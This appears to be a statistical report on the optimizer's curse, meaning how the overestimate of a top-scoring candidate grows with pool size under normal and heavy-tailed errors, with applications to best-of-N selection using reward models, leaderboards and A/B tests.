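# How selection error grows with the number of AI-generated candidates

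## What selection error is and why picking the top score produces it

Selection error is the amount by which an option's score overstates its true value when the option was chosen for having the highest score. It occurs when people measure many options imperfectly and keep the one that looks best, as in drug screening, stock picking, and choosing among AI-generated text, code or designs.

A firm might ask a language model for 1,000 versions of a web page, show each version to 500 visitors, and ship the one with the highest share of buyers. If all 1,000 versions are equally good, and 5% of visitors buy from any of them in the long run, the measured rates will still differ by luck. With 500 visitors per version, luck typically moves a measured rate about one percentage point up or down, and the luckiest of the 1,000 will show a rate a little above 8%. The firm therefore expects about three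 points more than the 5% it will get once the page is live. That gap comes entirely from picking the highest of 1,000 measured rates.

### Score, true value and error

Call each option a candidate, and the whole set of N candidates the pool. A candidate has a true value V, which is what the chooser wants (here, the long-run share of visitors who buy), and a score U, which is what the chooser sees. The gap between them is the error X, so that

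U = V + X.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) defines "true value" as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. In a pool of candidates, s is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the web-page case, s is zero and σ is about one percentage point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same equation for reward models, which developers train to score AI outputs as people would. In best-of-N, a developer scores N answers from a language model to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

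Part of X is usually sampling noise, the error that fresh data would average out. If the firm shows the winning page to another 100,000 visitors, its lucky 8% falls back to 5%. Metric mismatch is error that remains with fresh data because the metric measures the wrong thing. A page with a fake countdown clock may raise purchases this week but lose customers for good. If the firm wants lasting customers, that page's score will be just as misleading after a million more visitors.

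Public rankings of AI models are a clear example of sampling noise. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards on which each model's score is its average over a fixed set of tasks. Each average is an unbiased estimate of that model's ability, but the top score in the ranking is inflated. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks and 173 ranked models, they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% overstates their ability by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They also ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, and the leader's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. Halving the tasks increases the noise, so this difference is larger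 than the full benchmarks would give. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark needs four times as many tasks to halve it.

Mismatch is harder to isolate because real metrics tend to mix it with noise. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared five ways of generating candidate data transformations for training image classifiers. Each candidate was scored after one pass through the training data, as a proxy for the result after 20 passes. On one dataset, the correlation between the two was 0.76, and brute-force search ranked in the middle on both. In another setting, the correlation was about zero, and brute-force search, which picks the highest of thousands of one-pass scores, had the highest average score of the five methods but the lowest average result after full training. The methods differed in where their candidates came from as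 well as in how many they scored. Separating those effects would require a control that runs full training on a random sample of the brute-force candidates.

### Overestimate, true gain and shortfall

Three numbers describe the result of a selection, and people often confuse them. The overestimate is the winner's score minus its true value, which is the winner's error X. The true gain is the winner's true value minus the pool's average true value, or how much better the winner is than a random pick would be on average. The shortfall is the highest true value in the pool minus the winner's true value.

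Suppose three pages have true purchase rates of 4.0%, 5.2% and 5.8%, and score 4.4%, 6.9% and 6.1%. The firm ships the middle page because it has the top score. That score overestimates the page's true rate by 1.7 percentage points. The page's true gain over the pool average of 5.0% is only 0.2 points, and it falls short of the best page by 0.6 points. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the overestimate and the shortfall the "selective" winner's curse and regret, and shows that the overestimate equals the shortfall plus the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the best candidate's true value. In this example, 1.7 = 0.6 + 1.1. A finance team forecasting next quarter's sales has to worry about the overestimate, while a designer who only wants the best available page cares about the shortfall and can ignore the score once the choice is made.

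The shortfall can also be large when no answer gets a lucky score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one prompt, whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the scoring model gives all four the same top mark, the pick is effectively random and its expected quality is about 0.74. The expected shortfall is then 0.16, and the average true gain over picking at random is zero.

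The true gain and the overestimate can both grow as the pool gets larger. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s and σ, then on average a share s²/(s² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the pool's average score is real and the rest is error. When s equals σ, a 3-point lead consists on average of 1.5 points of true gain and 1.5 points of overestimate. A 4-point lead, from a larger pool, consists of 2 points of each. A firm that tests more pages therefore tends to end up with both a better page and a larger overestimate of how good it is, so a large overestimate is not evidence that the selection was a waste.

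Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of a winner's lead is real. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions. They then picked the best of each four on a subset of the questions and checked the pick on the questions outside it. When the subset had only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over its rivals was real, depending on the model and the task. The formula that assumes normal distributions predicted the real share to within 0.064 on average, over subsets of 8 to 256 questions. It overestimated the real share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, a sign that the shape of the distributions matters as well as their spread.

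### Why unbiased scores become biased once someone picks the top one

Scores that are right on average can still be too high on average for the winner. A candidate's score is right on average over every test it might have gone through, including those in which it had bad luck and lost. Looking only at winners leaves out most of the bad luck that would offset the good luck.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a compact three-step proof. Let w be the candidate with the top score and b the candidate that is truly best.

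1. The winner's score is at least the score of b, because w has the top score: U_w ≥ U_b.
2. The expected score of b is its true value, V_b, because every score is unbiased.
3. The true value of b is at least the winner's true value, because b is truly best: V_b ≥ V_w.

Let w be the candidate with the top score and b the candidate with the highest true value. The errors don't affect which candidate is b, so if scores are unbiased, b's expected score equals its true value. Since w scores at least as high as b, and b's true value is at least as high as w's, w's expected score is at least its expected true value. The two can differ because the errors help determine which candidate is w, so unbiased scores for each candidate don't guarantee an unbiased score for the winner. Smith and Winkler called this expected overestimate the optimizer's curse. According to the blog post *Crossvalidation and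 the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), it vanishes only when the chooser is certain to pick the truly best candidate.

The argument holds even if the errors are not normal or independent, and even if some scores are more accurate than others. It does require each candidate's score to be unbiased. Metric mismatch violates this assumption, since the page with the countdown clock scores too high every time. A similar conclusion holds if the mismatch errors average zero across the pool and are independent of true value. A larger error then raises a candidate's chance of getting the top score, whatever its true value, so the winner's expected error is above average.

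The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which Smith and Winkler illustrate with three options whose true values are all zero. The scores are independent, unbiased and normal, with a standard deviation (σ) of 1. Each score has an even chance of falling below zero, but the top score falls below zero only when all three do, which happens one time in eight. The top score averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, and all of that is overestimate because the true values are zero. The true gain and the shortfall are both zero because the options are equally good. The overestimate scales with σ, so if three equally good web pages were scored with a σ of one percentage point, the winner would look 0.85 points better than it is, on average. The overestimate grows as options are added, but by less each time.

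Equal true values are the least favourable case. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly, a distance Δ apart, and found that the expected overestimate shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. With Δ equal to one error spread, the expected overestimate is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At two spreads the figures are 0.21 and 92%, and at three they are 0.07 and 98%. These overestimates come from their 2007 correction of a simulation error, and they shrink considerably more slowly than the ones printed in 2006. The bias follows the same pattern in company A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly assigned users. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), it typically grows with sampling variability and falls as the true effect gets larger.

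When all the scores are equally reliable and the chooser knows nothing else about the candidates, the top-scoring one is still the best bet, but on average it is worth less than its score. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman places the harm in the forecast. A planner who takes the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then adds up the expected payoffs, will overestimate the total even if every choice was the best one available on the evidence.

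### Where the idea comes from

The same effect first drew attention in the oil business, where, by Thaler's (1988) account, three Atlantic Richfield engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the "winner's curse" in 1971. They hypothesized that a company whose estimates are right on average across all the tracts it bids for will still have overestimated the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* restates this hypothesis and supports it with a formal model. Decision analysis applies the same idea to one analyst valuing many options, rather than many bidders valuing one tract.

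### Light and heavy tails

How large the overestimate becomes as the pool grows depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. A distribution has a light tail if the probability of large values falls at least exponentially fast, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares human height, which is light-tailed, with city population, which is heavy-tailed. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but New York has about 800 times as many people as the smallest American city with a population of at least 10,000.

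Kwa and colleagues state the formal test. The error X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

A distribution has a heavy tail if its tail probability P(X > x) eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, however small t is. A normal distribution does not have a heavy tail, because its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), which is faster than e^(−tx) for any t. A power law, with P(X > x) ≈ x^(−α), does have one. The exponent α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means more frequent extreme errors. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 6 is over a million times rarer than one above 3. If they follow a power law with α = 2, it is only four times rarer.

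Under a literal reading of the test, any metric with a ceiling is light-tailed, including a purchase rate, which cannot exceed 100%. But Kwa and colleagues treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. If the web firm scored its pages by revenue per visitor instead, one very large order could put a mediocre page on top, and the errors might well be heavy-tailed in this sense.

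When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the likely cause is one extreme value rather than two moderately large ones. A candidate's score, U = V + X, is the sum of its true value V and an error X. If errors have a much heavier tail than true values, an extreme score most likely reflects an extreme error, and the winner's true value can fall back to the pool's average as selection gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which they quote in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

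## How the overestimate grows when errors are normally distributed

With normal errors, the overestimate grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. If a web firm tests a million equally good pages instead of ten, with the same number of visitors for each, the winner's overestimate only about triples.

The derivation is simplest when all candidates are equally good (s = 0). The top score then goes to the candidate with the largest error, so the expected overestimate is the average size of the largest of N errors.

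### Where the largest of N errors falls

Measure errors in units of σ, and let Φ(x) be the chance that a single error falls below x. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N fall below x is

P(largest error ≤ x) = Φ(x)^N.

For 1,000 candidates, the chance that every error stays below 2σ is about one in ten billion. That chance rises to 26% for 3σ and 97% for 4σ, so the largest error is between 3σ and 4σ about 70% of the time.

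The largest of N standard normal errors is roughly the value b that a single error exceeds with probability 1/N, so 1 − Φ(b) = 1/N. For N = 1,000, b is 3.09. The largest error falls below b with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

The overestimate grows slowly because normally distributed errors become rare increasingly quickly as they get larger. An error above 4σ is about 43 times rarer than one above 3σ, an error above 5σ is about 110 times rarer again, and an error above 6σ is about another 290 times rarer. Each additional σ of overestimate therefore requires multiplying the number of candidates by a larger factor than the last. The dominant factor in the tail probability is e^(−x²/2), where x is the error in units of σ. Setting it equal to 1/N for N candidates gives x = √(2 ln N), the usual shorthand for the growth rate.

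The exact average needs an integral. Any of the N errors can be the largest, and for an error of size x to be the largest, the other N − 1 must fall below it. With φ for the bell curve itself, the average is

κ(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

taken over all x. When the candidates are equally good, the expected overestimate is σκ(N). The average of 0.85 that Smith and Winkler found for three worthless options is κ(3). For larger N a computer has to do the integral. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a few lines of code for the expected gap between the largest and smallest of N draws. By symmetry that gap is 2κ(N), so his value of 5.015 for 100 draws makes κ(100) about 2.51.

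For 1,000 candidates κ is 3.24, so the overestimate in the web-page example, where σ was just under one point, was about three points.

### A ceiling of σ√(2 ln N)

The expected value of the largest of N normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 ln N). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), a paper on repeated choice among many options, gives a short proof in an appendix. Let M be the largest error and t be any positive number.

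1. The quantity e^(tM) is one of the N terms e^(tX), so it is at most their sum.
2. Each term e^(tX) averages e^(t²σ²/2), a standard property of the normal distribution. The average of e^(tM) is therefore at most N·e^(t²σ²/2).
3. The exponential curve bends upward, so e^(t·E[M]) is at most the average of e^(tM). This is Jensen's inequality.
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.

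This holds for every t, so one can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

The proof doesn't assume the errors are independent, so the ceiling holds however they are related. Its weak step is the first, which replaces the largest term with the sum of all the terms. When several errors are close to the largest, that sum is much bigger than the largest term, and the ceiling is well above the true average.

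The same appendix gives a lower bound for independent errors of σ√(ln N)/√(π ln 2), or about 0.68σ√(ln N), which is exact at N = 2. The upper bound is about 1.41σ√(ln N), so the overestimate grows as √(ln N), with the multiplier uncertain by a factor of about two.

### The Gumbel limit

A better approximation comes from the whole distribution of the largest error. Take the point b that one draw in N exceeds, and move a little further out, to b + y/b. The tail's main factor becomes

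e^(−(b + y/b)²/2) = e^(−b²/2) · e^(−y) · e^(−y²/(2b²)).

When b is large the last factor is close to 1, so the chance that one error exceeds b + y/b is about e^(−y)/N. The chance that none of the N errors exceeds it is then

(1 − e^(−y)/N)^N → exp(−e^(−y)) as N grows.

The right-hand side is the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer right tail than left and a mean equal to Euler's constant, γ ≈ 0.577. The average largest error is therefore about b + γ/b, in units of σ. For N = 1,000, this gives 3.09 + 0.19 = 3.28, compared with an exact value of 3.24.

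DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend a neater version of the same idea:

κ(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − e^(−γ)/N),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a point on the bell curve. Since e^(−γ) is about 0.56, this is the point that one draw in 1.78N exceeds. For a few hundred candidates or fewer, the formula of Chen and Tyler (1999), in *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples*, is usually closer, and it fits in one spreadsheet cell: Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)).

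The Gumbel limit also gives the standard deviation of the largest error across pools, roughly 1.28/b, which shrinks as N grows. More exact values are about 0.59σ for 10 candidates, 0.35σ for 1,000 and 0.25σ for a million. So with a larger pool of equally good candidates, the winner's overestimate is larger and easier to predict.

### How far the square-root formula overshoots

The table gives κ(N) beside the square-root formula and the Gumbel-based approximation. All values are in units of σ.

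| N | κ(N) | √(2 ln N) | Overshoot of √(2 ln N) | Φ⁻¹(1 − e^(−γ)/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% | 3.26 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% | 3.86 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 4.80 | 9% | 4.39 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% | 4.87 |
| 10 million | 5.30 | 5.68 | 7% | 5.31 |
| 100 million | 5.71 | 6.07 | 6% | 5.71 |
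| 1 billion | 6.09 | 6.44 | 6% | 6.09 |

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula κ(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which matches the second column to within about 0.01 for up to 100 million candidates.

Going from 10 to 100 candidates adds 0.97σ to the expected largest error, while going from 100 million to a billion adds only 0.38σ. A single candidate scores at least 5σ above its true value about once in 3.5 million tries, but the winner of two million equally good candidates typically scores about 5σ above its true value.

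The square-root formula is too high in every row. It also understates growth in proportional terms: between 10 and a million candidates κ(N) rises by a factor of 3.2, and √(2 ln N) by only 2.4. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives the next term in the expansion:

κ(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N)).

The correction falls only from 0.45 at a thousand candidates to 0.38 at a million. By this expansion, the square-root formula is within 1% of the true value only at around 10^70 candidates. DasGupta and colleagues urge people not to use the formula as an approximation "unless n is fantastically large".

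Their simulation shows how the overshoot can hide real signals. Of 10,000 noisy readings, 60 contained a real signal about three standard deviations of the error high. A well-known rule keeps only readings beyond √(2 ln N), on the assumption that the largest pure error will be about that size. Here the rule set a cutoff of 4.29 and found 6 of the 60 signals on average. A cutoff of about 3.8, the median size of the largest of 10,000 errors, found nearly 14, with somewhat more false alarms.

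The same shortcut affects a calculation about language models in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026). Dalal, Hallak and colleagues studied beam search, in which a program generates several possible next steps in a chain of reasoning, scores them and continues only from the best. They assume that one step in the pool is right and the rest are equally wrong, with the right one better by Δ, and calculate how large the pool can get before the highest-scoring wrong step is expected to outscore the right one. Their first formula for the expected highest score among the wrong steps is a Gumbel approximation. It works well, giving 1.77σ for 15 wrong steps when the exact value is 1.74σ. To get a simple rule, they replace it with √(2 ln N), which gives 2.33σ. If Δ = 2.33σ, their rule limits the pool to 16 candidates, while using κ(N) instead gives a limit of a little over 60.

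Even past either limit, selection does no worse than choosing at random from the same pool, because in this setup the right step is still more likely to get the top score than any single wrong step.

### Adding real differences between candidates

Now suppose the candidates differ, and their true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, independent of the errors. The scores are then also normal, with standard deviation √(s² + σ²). The winner's score is the largest of N draws from this distribution, so on average it exceeds the mean score by κ(N)√(s² + σ²).

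Regression to the mean determines how much of this lead is real. Let r = s²/(s² + σ²), the share of the variation in scores that comes from true values. The covariance between V − rU and U is

s² − r(s² + σ²) = 0.

For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so V − rU has the same average, m − rm, whatever the score is. The expected true value of a candidate with score U is therefore

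E[V | U] = m + r(U − m).

This also holds for the winner. Selection uses only the scores, and when candidates are independent, the scores of the losers carry no information about the winner's true value beyond what its own score already gives. Multiplying the winner's average lead by r gives the true gain, and the rest of the lead is the overestimate:

true gain = s²κ(N)/√(s² + σ²)

overestimate = σ²κ(N)/√(s² + σ²)

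The overestimate and the true gain both grow in proportion to κ(N), so their ratio is σ²/s² for any N. Hu and Tang reach the same formulas in their model of self-rewritten instructions, and note that the one for true gain is the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring.

When s is zero, the second formula reduces to σκ(N), as before. Small real differences between candidates barely lower the overestimate. If s is a fifth of σ, the overestimate is only 2% smaller than for identical candidates. With Smith and Winkler's three evenly spaced options, a gap of 0.2σ lowers it from 0.85σ to 0.84σ.

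### An example with noisy scores

Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have a standard deviation of 2, so that differences in true value account for a fifth of the variance in scores. The table compares this case with one in which the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| N | Overestimate (s = 1, σ = 2) | True gain (s = 1, σ = 2) | Overestimate (s = 1, σ = 1) | True gain (s = 1, σ = 1) |
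|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 8.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With σ = 2, the overestimate is four times the true gain in every row. Going from ten candidates to a million adds 1.5 to the true gain and 5.9 to the overestimate. With a million candidates, the winner's score is 10.9 above the average candidate's, but its true gain is 2.2.

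Halving the error can raise the true gain more than adding candidates does. A thousand candidates scored with σ = 1 give a true gain of 2.29, slightly more than the 2.18 from a million candidates scored with σ = 2. If the error is all sampling noise, halving it takes four times as many tests per candidate, but the thousand candidates would still need only 0.4% as many tests in total as the million.

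### What the slow growth depends on

The results above rest on three assumptions, and the first is that the errors are normal. The overestimate grows like the square root of a logarithm because of the factor e^(−x²/2) in the normal density. A different tail gives a different growth rate, and a heavy tail can make the overestimate grow much faster.

Even a mild departure from normality visibly changes the extremes. The number of buyers among 500 visitors is slightly skewed, so large overestimates are more likely than equally large underestimates. For 1,000 pages with a true rate of 5%, the normal formula gives a highest measured rate of about 8.2%, while the exact distribution of counts gives 8.4%.

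The second assumption is that candidates are independent. When their errors are correlated, the largest error is usually smaller. Answers that one language model writes to the same prompt tend to be similar, so N of them are equivalent to fewer than N independent candidates.

Dependence between errors can also increase the overestimate. If two errors are always equal and opposite, the larger averages 0.80σ, compared with 0.56σ for two independent errors. With 1,000 errors, dependence can raise the expected largest only slightly, from 3.24σ to at most 3.37σ, according to an inequality that DasGupta and colleagues take from Lai and Robbins (1976).

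An error that every candidate shares doesn't affect which one wins. Hu and Tang treat this case separately because each rewrite in their experiments competes with the same current instruction on the same questions. If that instruction happens to do badly on those questions, every rewrite looks better by the same amount. The shared error averages zero on fresh questions, and only the part of the error that differs between rewrites is multiplied by κ(N).

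The third assumption is that measurement effort per candidate stays the same as N grows, which keeps σ constant. The web firm meets this condition only if it finds another 500 visitors for every page it adds. If it spread the same 500,000 visitors over 10,000 pages instead of 1,000, σ would rise by a factor of 3.2, while κ(N) would rise only from 3.24 to 3.85.

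## How the overestimate grows when very large errors are common

When very large errors are common, the overestimate can grow as a power of the number of candidates instead of the square root of its logarithm. If errors follow a power law with tail index α = 3, increasing the number of equally good candidates from a thousand to a million multiplies the winner's overestimate by 10, compared with 1.5 for normal errors.

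The candidates here are again independent and, unless stated otherwise, equally good, so the overestimate is simply the largest of N errors.

### Three shapes for the largest error

The extreme-value theorem describes the largest of N independent draws from almost any distribution. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the possible outcomes in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a full proof in 1943. Shift and rescale the largest draw by suitable amounts for each N. If its distribution then settles down as N grows, it settles into one of three shapes. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an analysis of language models that grade answers, lists the chance that the rescaled largest draw falls below x:

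- Gumbel: exp(−e^(−x)), for any x (the limit for normal errors)
- Fréchet: exp(−x^(−α)), for x above 0
- Weibull: exp(−(−x)^α), for x up to 0, which is a ceiling

The distribution of the largest draw can settle into only three families of shapes, because its shape must stay the same as the number of draws grows. The largest of 2,000 draws is the larger of two winners, each the largest of 1,000. If the shape has already settled, the larger of the two winners must have the same shape as each winner, apart from a shift or a change of scale. The chance that both winners fall below x is the square of the chance that one does, so squaring the formula for that chance must only shift or rescale it. Only the Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull families have this property. Squaring the Gumbel formula shifts it to the right by ln 2, squaring the Fréchet formula stretches it by a factor of 2^(1/α), and squaring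 the Weibull formula shrinks the distance to the ceiling by the same factor.

The tail of the original distribution determines which shape appears. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) matches light tails in general to the Gumbel shape, power laws to the Fréchet, and bounded distributions such as the beta to the Weibull. This is a good rule of thumb, but the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, is an important exception because it has a heavy tail by the formal test and still leads to the Gumbel shape. As N increases, the size of the Gumbel shift shrinks for normal errors, stays constant for exponential ones and grows for lognormal ones, so the three have quite different growth laws.

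### Growth laws for five kinds of tail

When errors are bounded, the largest error levels off as the number of candidates grows. If errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected largest error among N candidates is 1 − 2/(N + 1), so every tenfold increase in candidates removes about nine tenths of the remaining distance to 1. A language model that grades answers from 1 to 10 can never overrate one by more than 9 points, however many it grades.

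Exponential errors, for which P(X > x) = e^(−x), add a constant amount with each tenfold increase. To see why, picture N light bulbs whose lifetimes follow this distribution, with an average of 1. The first failure comes after 1/N on average, because N bulbs are at risk. An exponential lifetime has no memory, so the remaining N − 1 bulbs are as good as new, and the next failure takes another 1/(N − 1). The last bulb alone takes 1 more. The longest lifetime therefore averages

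1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58,

and ten times as many candidates add ln 10, or about 2.3.

Stretched exponentials have tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1, which is slower than an exponential but faster than a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected largest of N such errors grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ), even if the errors depend on each other, and that independent errors can reach this rate. With θ = ½, the overestimate can grow as fast as (ln N)².

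The largest of N lognormal errors is e raised to the largest of N normal errors, so its average is a little above e^κ(N). This average grows faster than any power of ln N but slower than any power of N.

If errors follow a power law with P(X > x) = x^(−α), one error in N exceeds N^(1/α) on average. The expected largest error among N candidates is a constant multiple of this level, about 1.35 times for α = 3 and 1.77 times for α = 2. For α of 1 or less, the expected error is infinite even for a single candidate.

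| Errors | Approximate growth of the expected largest | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | levels off at 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal, σ = 1 | √(2 ln N) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln N + 0.58 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Stretched exponential, θ = ½ | (ln N)² | 10.1 | 57.7 | 209 |
| Lognormal (logarithm has mean 0, spread 1) | e^√(2 ln N) | 5.6 | 27.4 | 134 |
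| Power law, α = 3 | 1.35 N^(1/3) | 2.9 | 13.5 | 135 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 1.77 N^(1/2) | 5.7 | 56 | 1,772 |

Each row uses its distribution's natural units, so the columns show growth better than relative size. Subtracting each distribution's mean and dividing by its standard deviation makes the rows comparable, except for the last, whose standard deviation is infinite. With ten candidates, the expected largest error is then between 1.4σ and 1.9σ in all six cases. With a million, it is 1.7σ for uniform errors, 4.9σ for normal, 13σ for exponential, 46σ for the stretched exponential, 61σ for lognormal and 155σ for the power law. The shape of the tail therefore matters little when picking the best of ten, but assuming a normal tail when picking the best of a million can underestimate the expected largest error by a factor of 30.

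The lognormal and the power law with α = 3 give almost the same overestimate at a million candidates. At a billion, the power law gives about 1,350 and the lognormal about 450. Data from a few thousand candidates will often fit both distributions.

### Why one extreme error decides the winner

When errors are normally distributed, the top few candidates have similar scores. The gap between the largest and second-largest of 1,000 errors averages about 0.3σ and shrinks as the number of candidates grows, so small differences in true value can still affect which candidate is selected.

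When errors follow a power law, the gap between the largest and second-largest errors grows with the number of candidates. On average, the second-largest error is 1 − 1/α times the largest, for any N. For α = 3, the two errors average 13.5 and 9.0 with 1,000 candidates, and 135 and 90 with a million. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, two randomly chosen candidates typically differ in true value by about 1, which is seldom enough to close such a gap.

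The likely cause of a single high score also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a candidate scores 4 above average. An error of at least 4 occurs once in about 32,000 candidates, while a true value and an error that are both at least 2 occur together once in about 1,900. The score is therefore much more likely to come from a combination of the two. If the errors instead follow the power law with α = 3, an error of at least 13.5 occurs once in about 2,500 candidates, while an error of at least 10.5 together with a true value of at least 3 occurs once in about 860,000. Almost every candidate that scores 13.5 above average therefore does so because of its error alone.

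The overestimate also becomes hard to predict. With normal errors, it varies less from pool to pool as pools get larger. With the power law at α = 3, the largest of 1,000 errors averages 13.5, but its median is 11.3, and in one pool out of a hundred it exceeds 46. A firm that has run a few such selections without trouble has therefore learned little about how large the next overestimate could be.

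### How to judge a tail from data

Analysts usually start with a normal probability plot. They sort the n measured values and plot each one against the value expected at the same rank in a normal sample of that size. Normal data fall on a straight line. If the largest values rise above the line, the upper tail is heavier than normal. An exponential probability plot uses the exponential distribution as the reference instead. A curve that bends downward at the top suggests a tail lighter than exponential, while a heavy tail makes the curve increasingly steep.

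The Hill estimator puts a number on the tail. If P(X > x) = x^(−α), the logarithm of X has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, and by the same lack of memory as in the light-bulb example, the amounts by which the logarithms exceed any cut-off also average 1/α. So one takes the k largest values, divides each by the next value down the list, X_(k+1), and averages the logarithms:

1/α ≈ (1/k) Σ ln(X_i / X_(k+1)).

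If the four largest values are 40, 20, 16 and 12, and the fifth is 10, the natural logs of the four values' ratios to the fifth average 0.68, and the estimated tail exponent α is about 1.5. The relative error of this estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of largest values used, so with k = 4 it is about 50%. A larger k reduces this error but includes ordinary values that may not follow the same power law as the tail. Analysts therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays nearly constant.

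For a normal sample, the estimate of α does not level off as the cut-off rises, so a single cut-off can be misleading. The estimate is about 6 with a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean and about 11 with a cut-off at three. Adding a constant to every value also changes the estimate, which matters for reward models because their scores often have an arbitrary zero.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) build on the Hill estimator in *Best-of-Tails* to choose how aggressively to select among a model's answers to each prompt. They use "heavy tail" in a different sense from this report. They rescale reward scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far each falls below 1, so a heavy tail means that many answers score close to the maximum. Because scores are capped at 1, a heavy-tailed prompt in their sense can't produce huge errors.

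### Measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues used these tools on two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and used Llama 7B-chat to generate another 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens.

Pythia's scores on random sequences looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the sequences from Llama, for which the exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier on the exponential plot could have come from a heavy tail, but the Hill plot was consistent with a light one. The Llama result matters more for Starling because text from a chat model is closer to what developers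 select from than random sequences are.

The researchers also searched for high scores with an automated method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence it found scored only about 1.9 points above the average for Llama's own output. This is some evidence that unlikely text does not get huge scores, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

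These measurements are of scores, but the overestimate depends on errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed score only if another heavy-tailed component offset it. That is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the error unknown, and a light-tailed metric can still be mostly error.

In a much larger and more recent dataset, Yano and colleagues used six reward models from the top of a public ranking to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics and programming. On one combination of problem set and model, the three extreme-value families described the scores reasonably well. Since those families include both light and heavy tails, this result alone doesn't show which kind reward model scores have.

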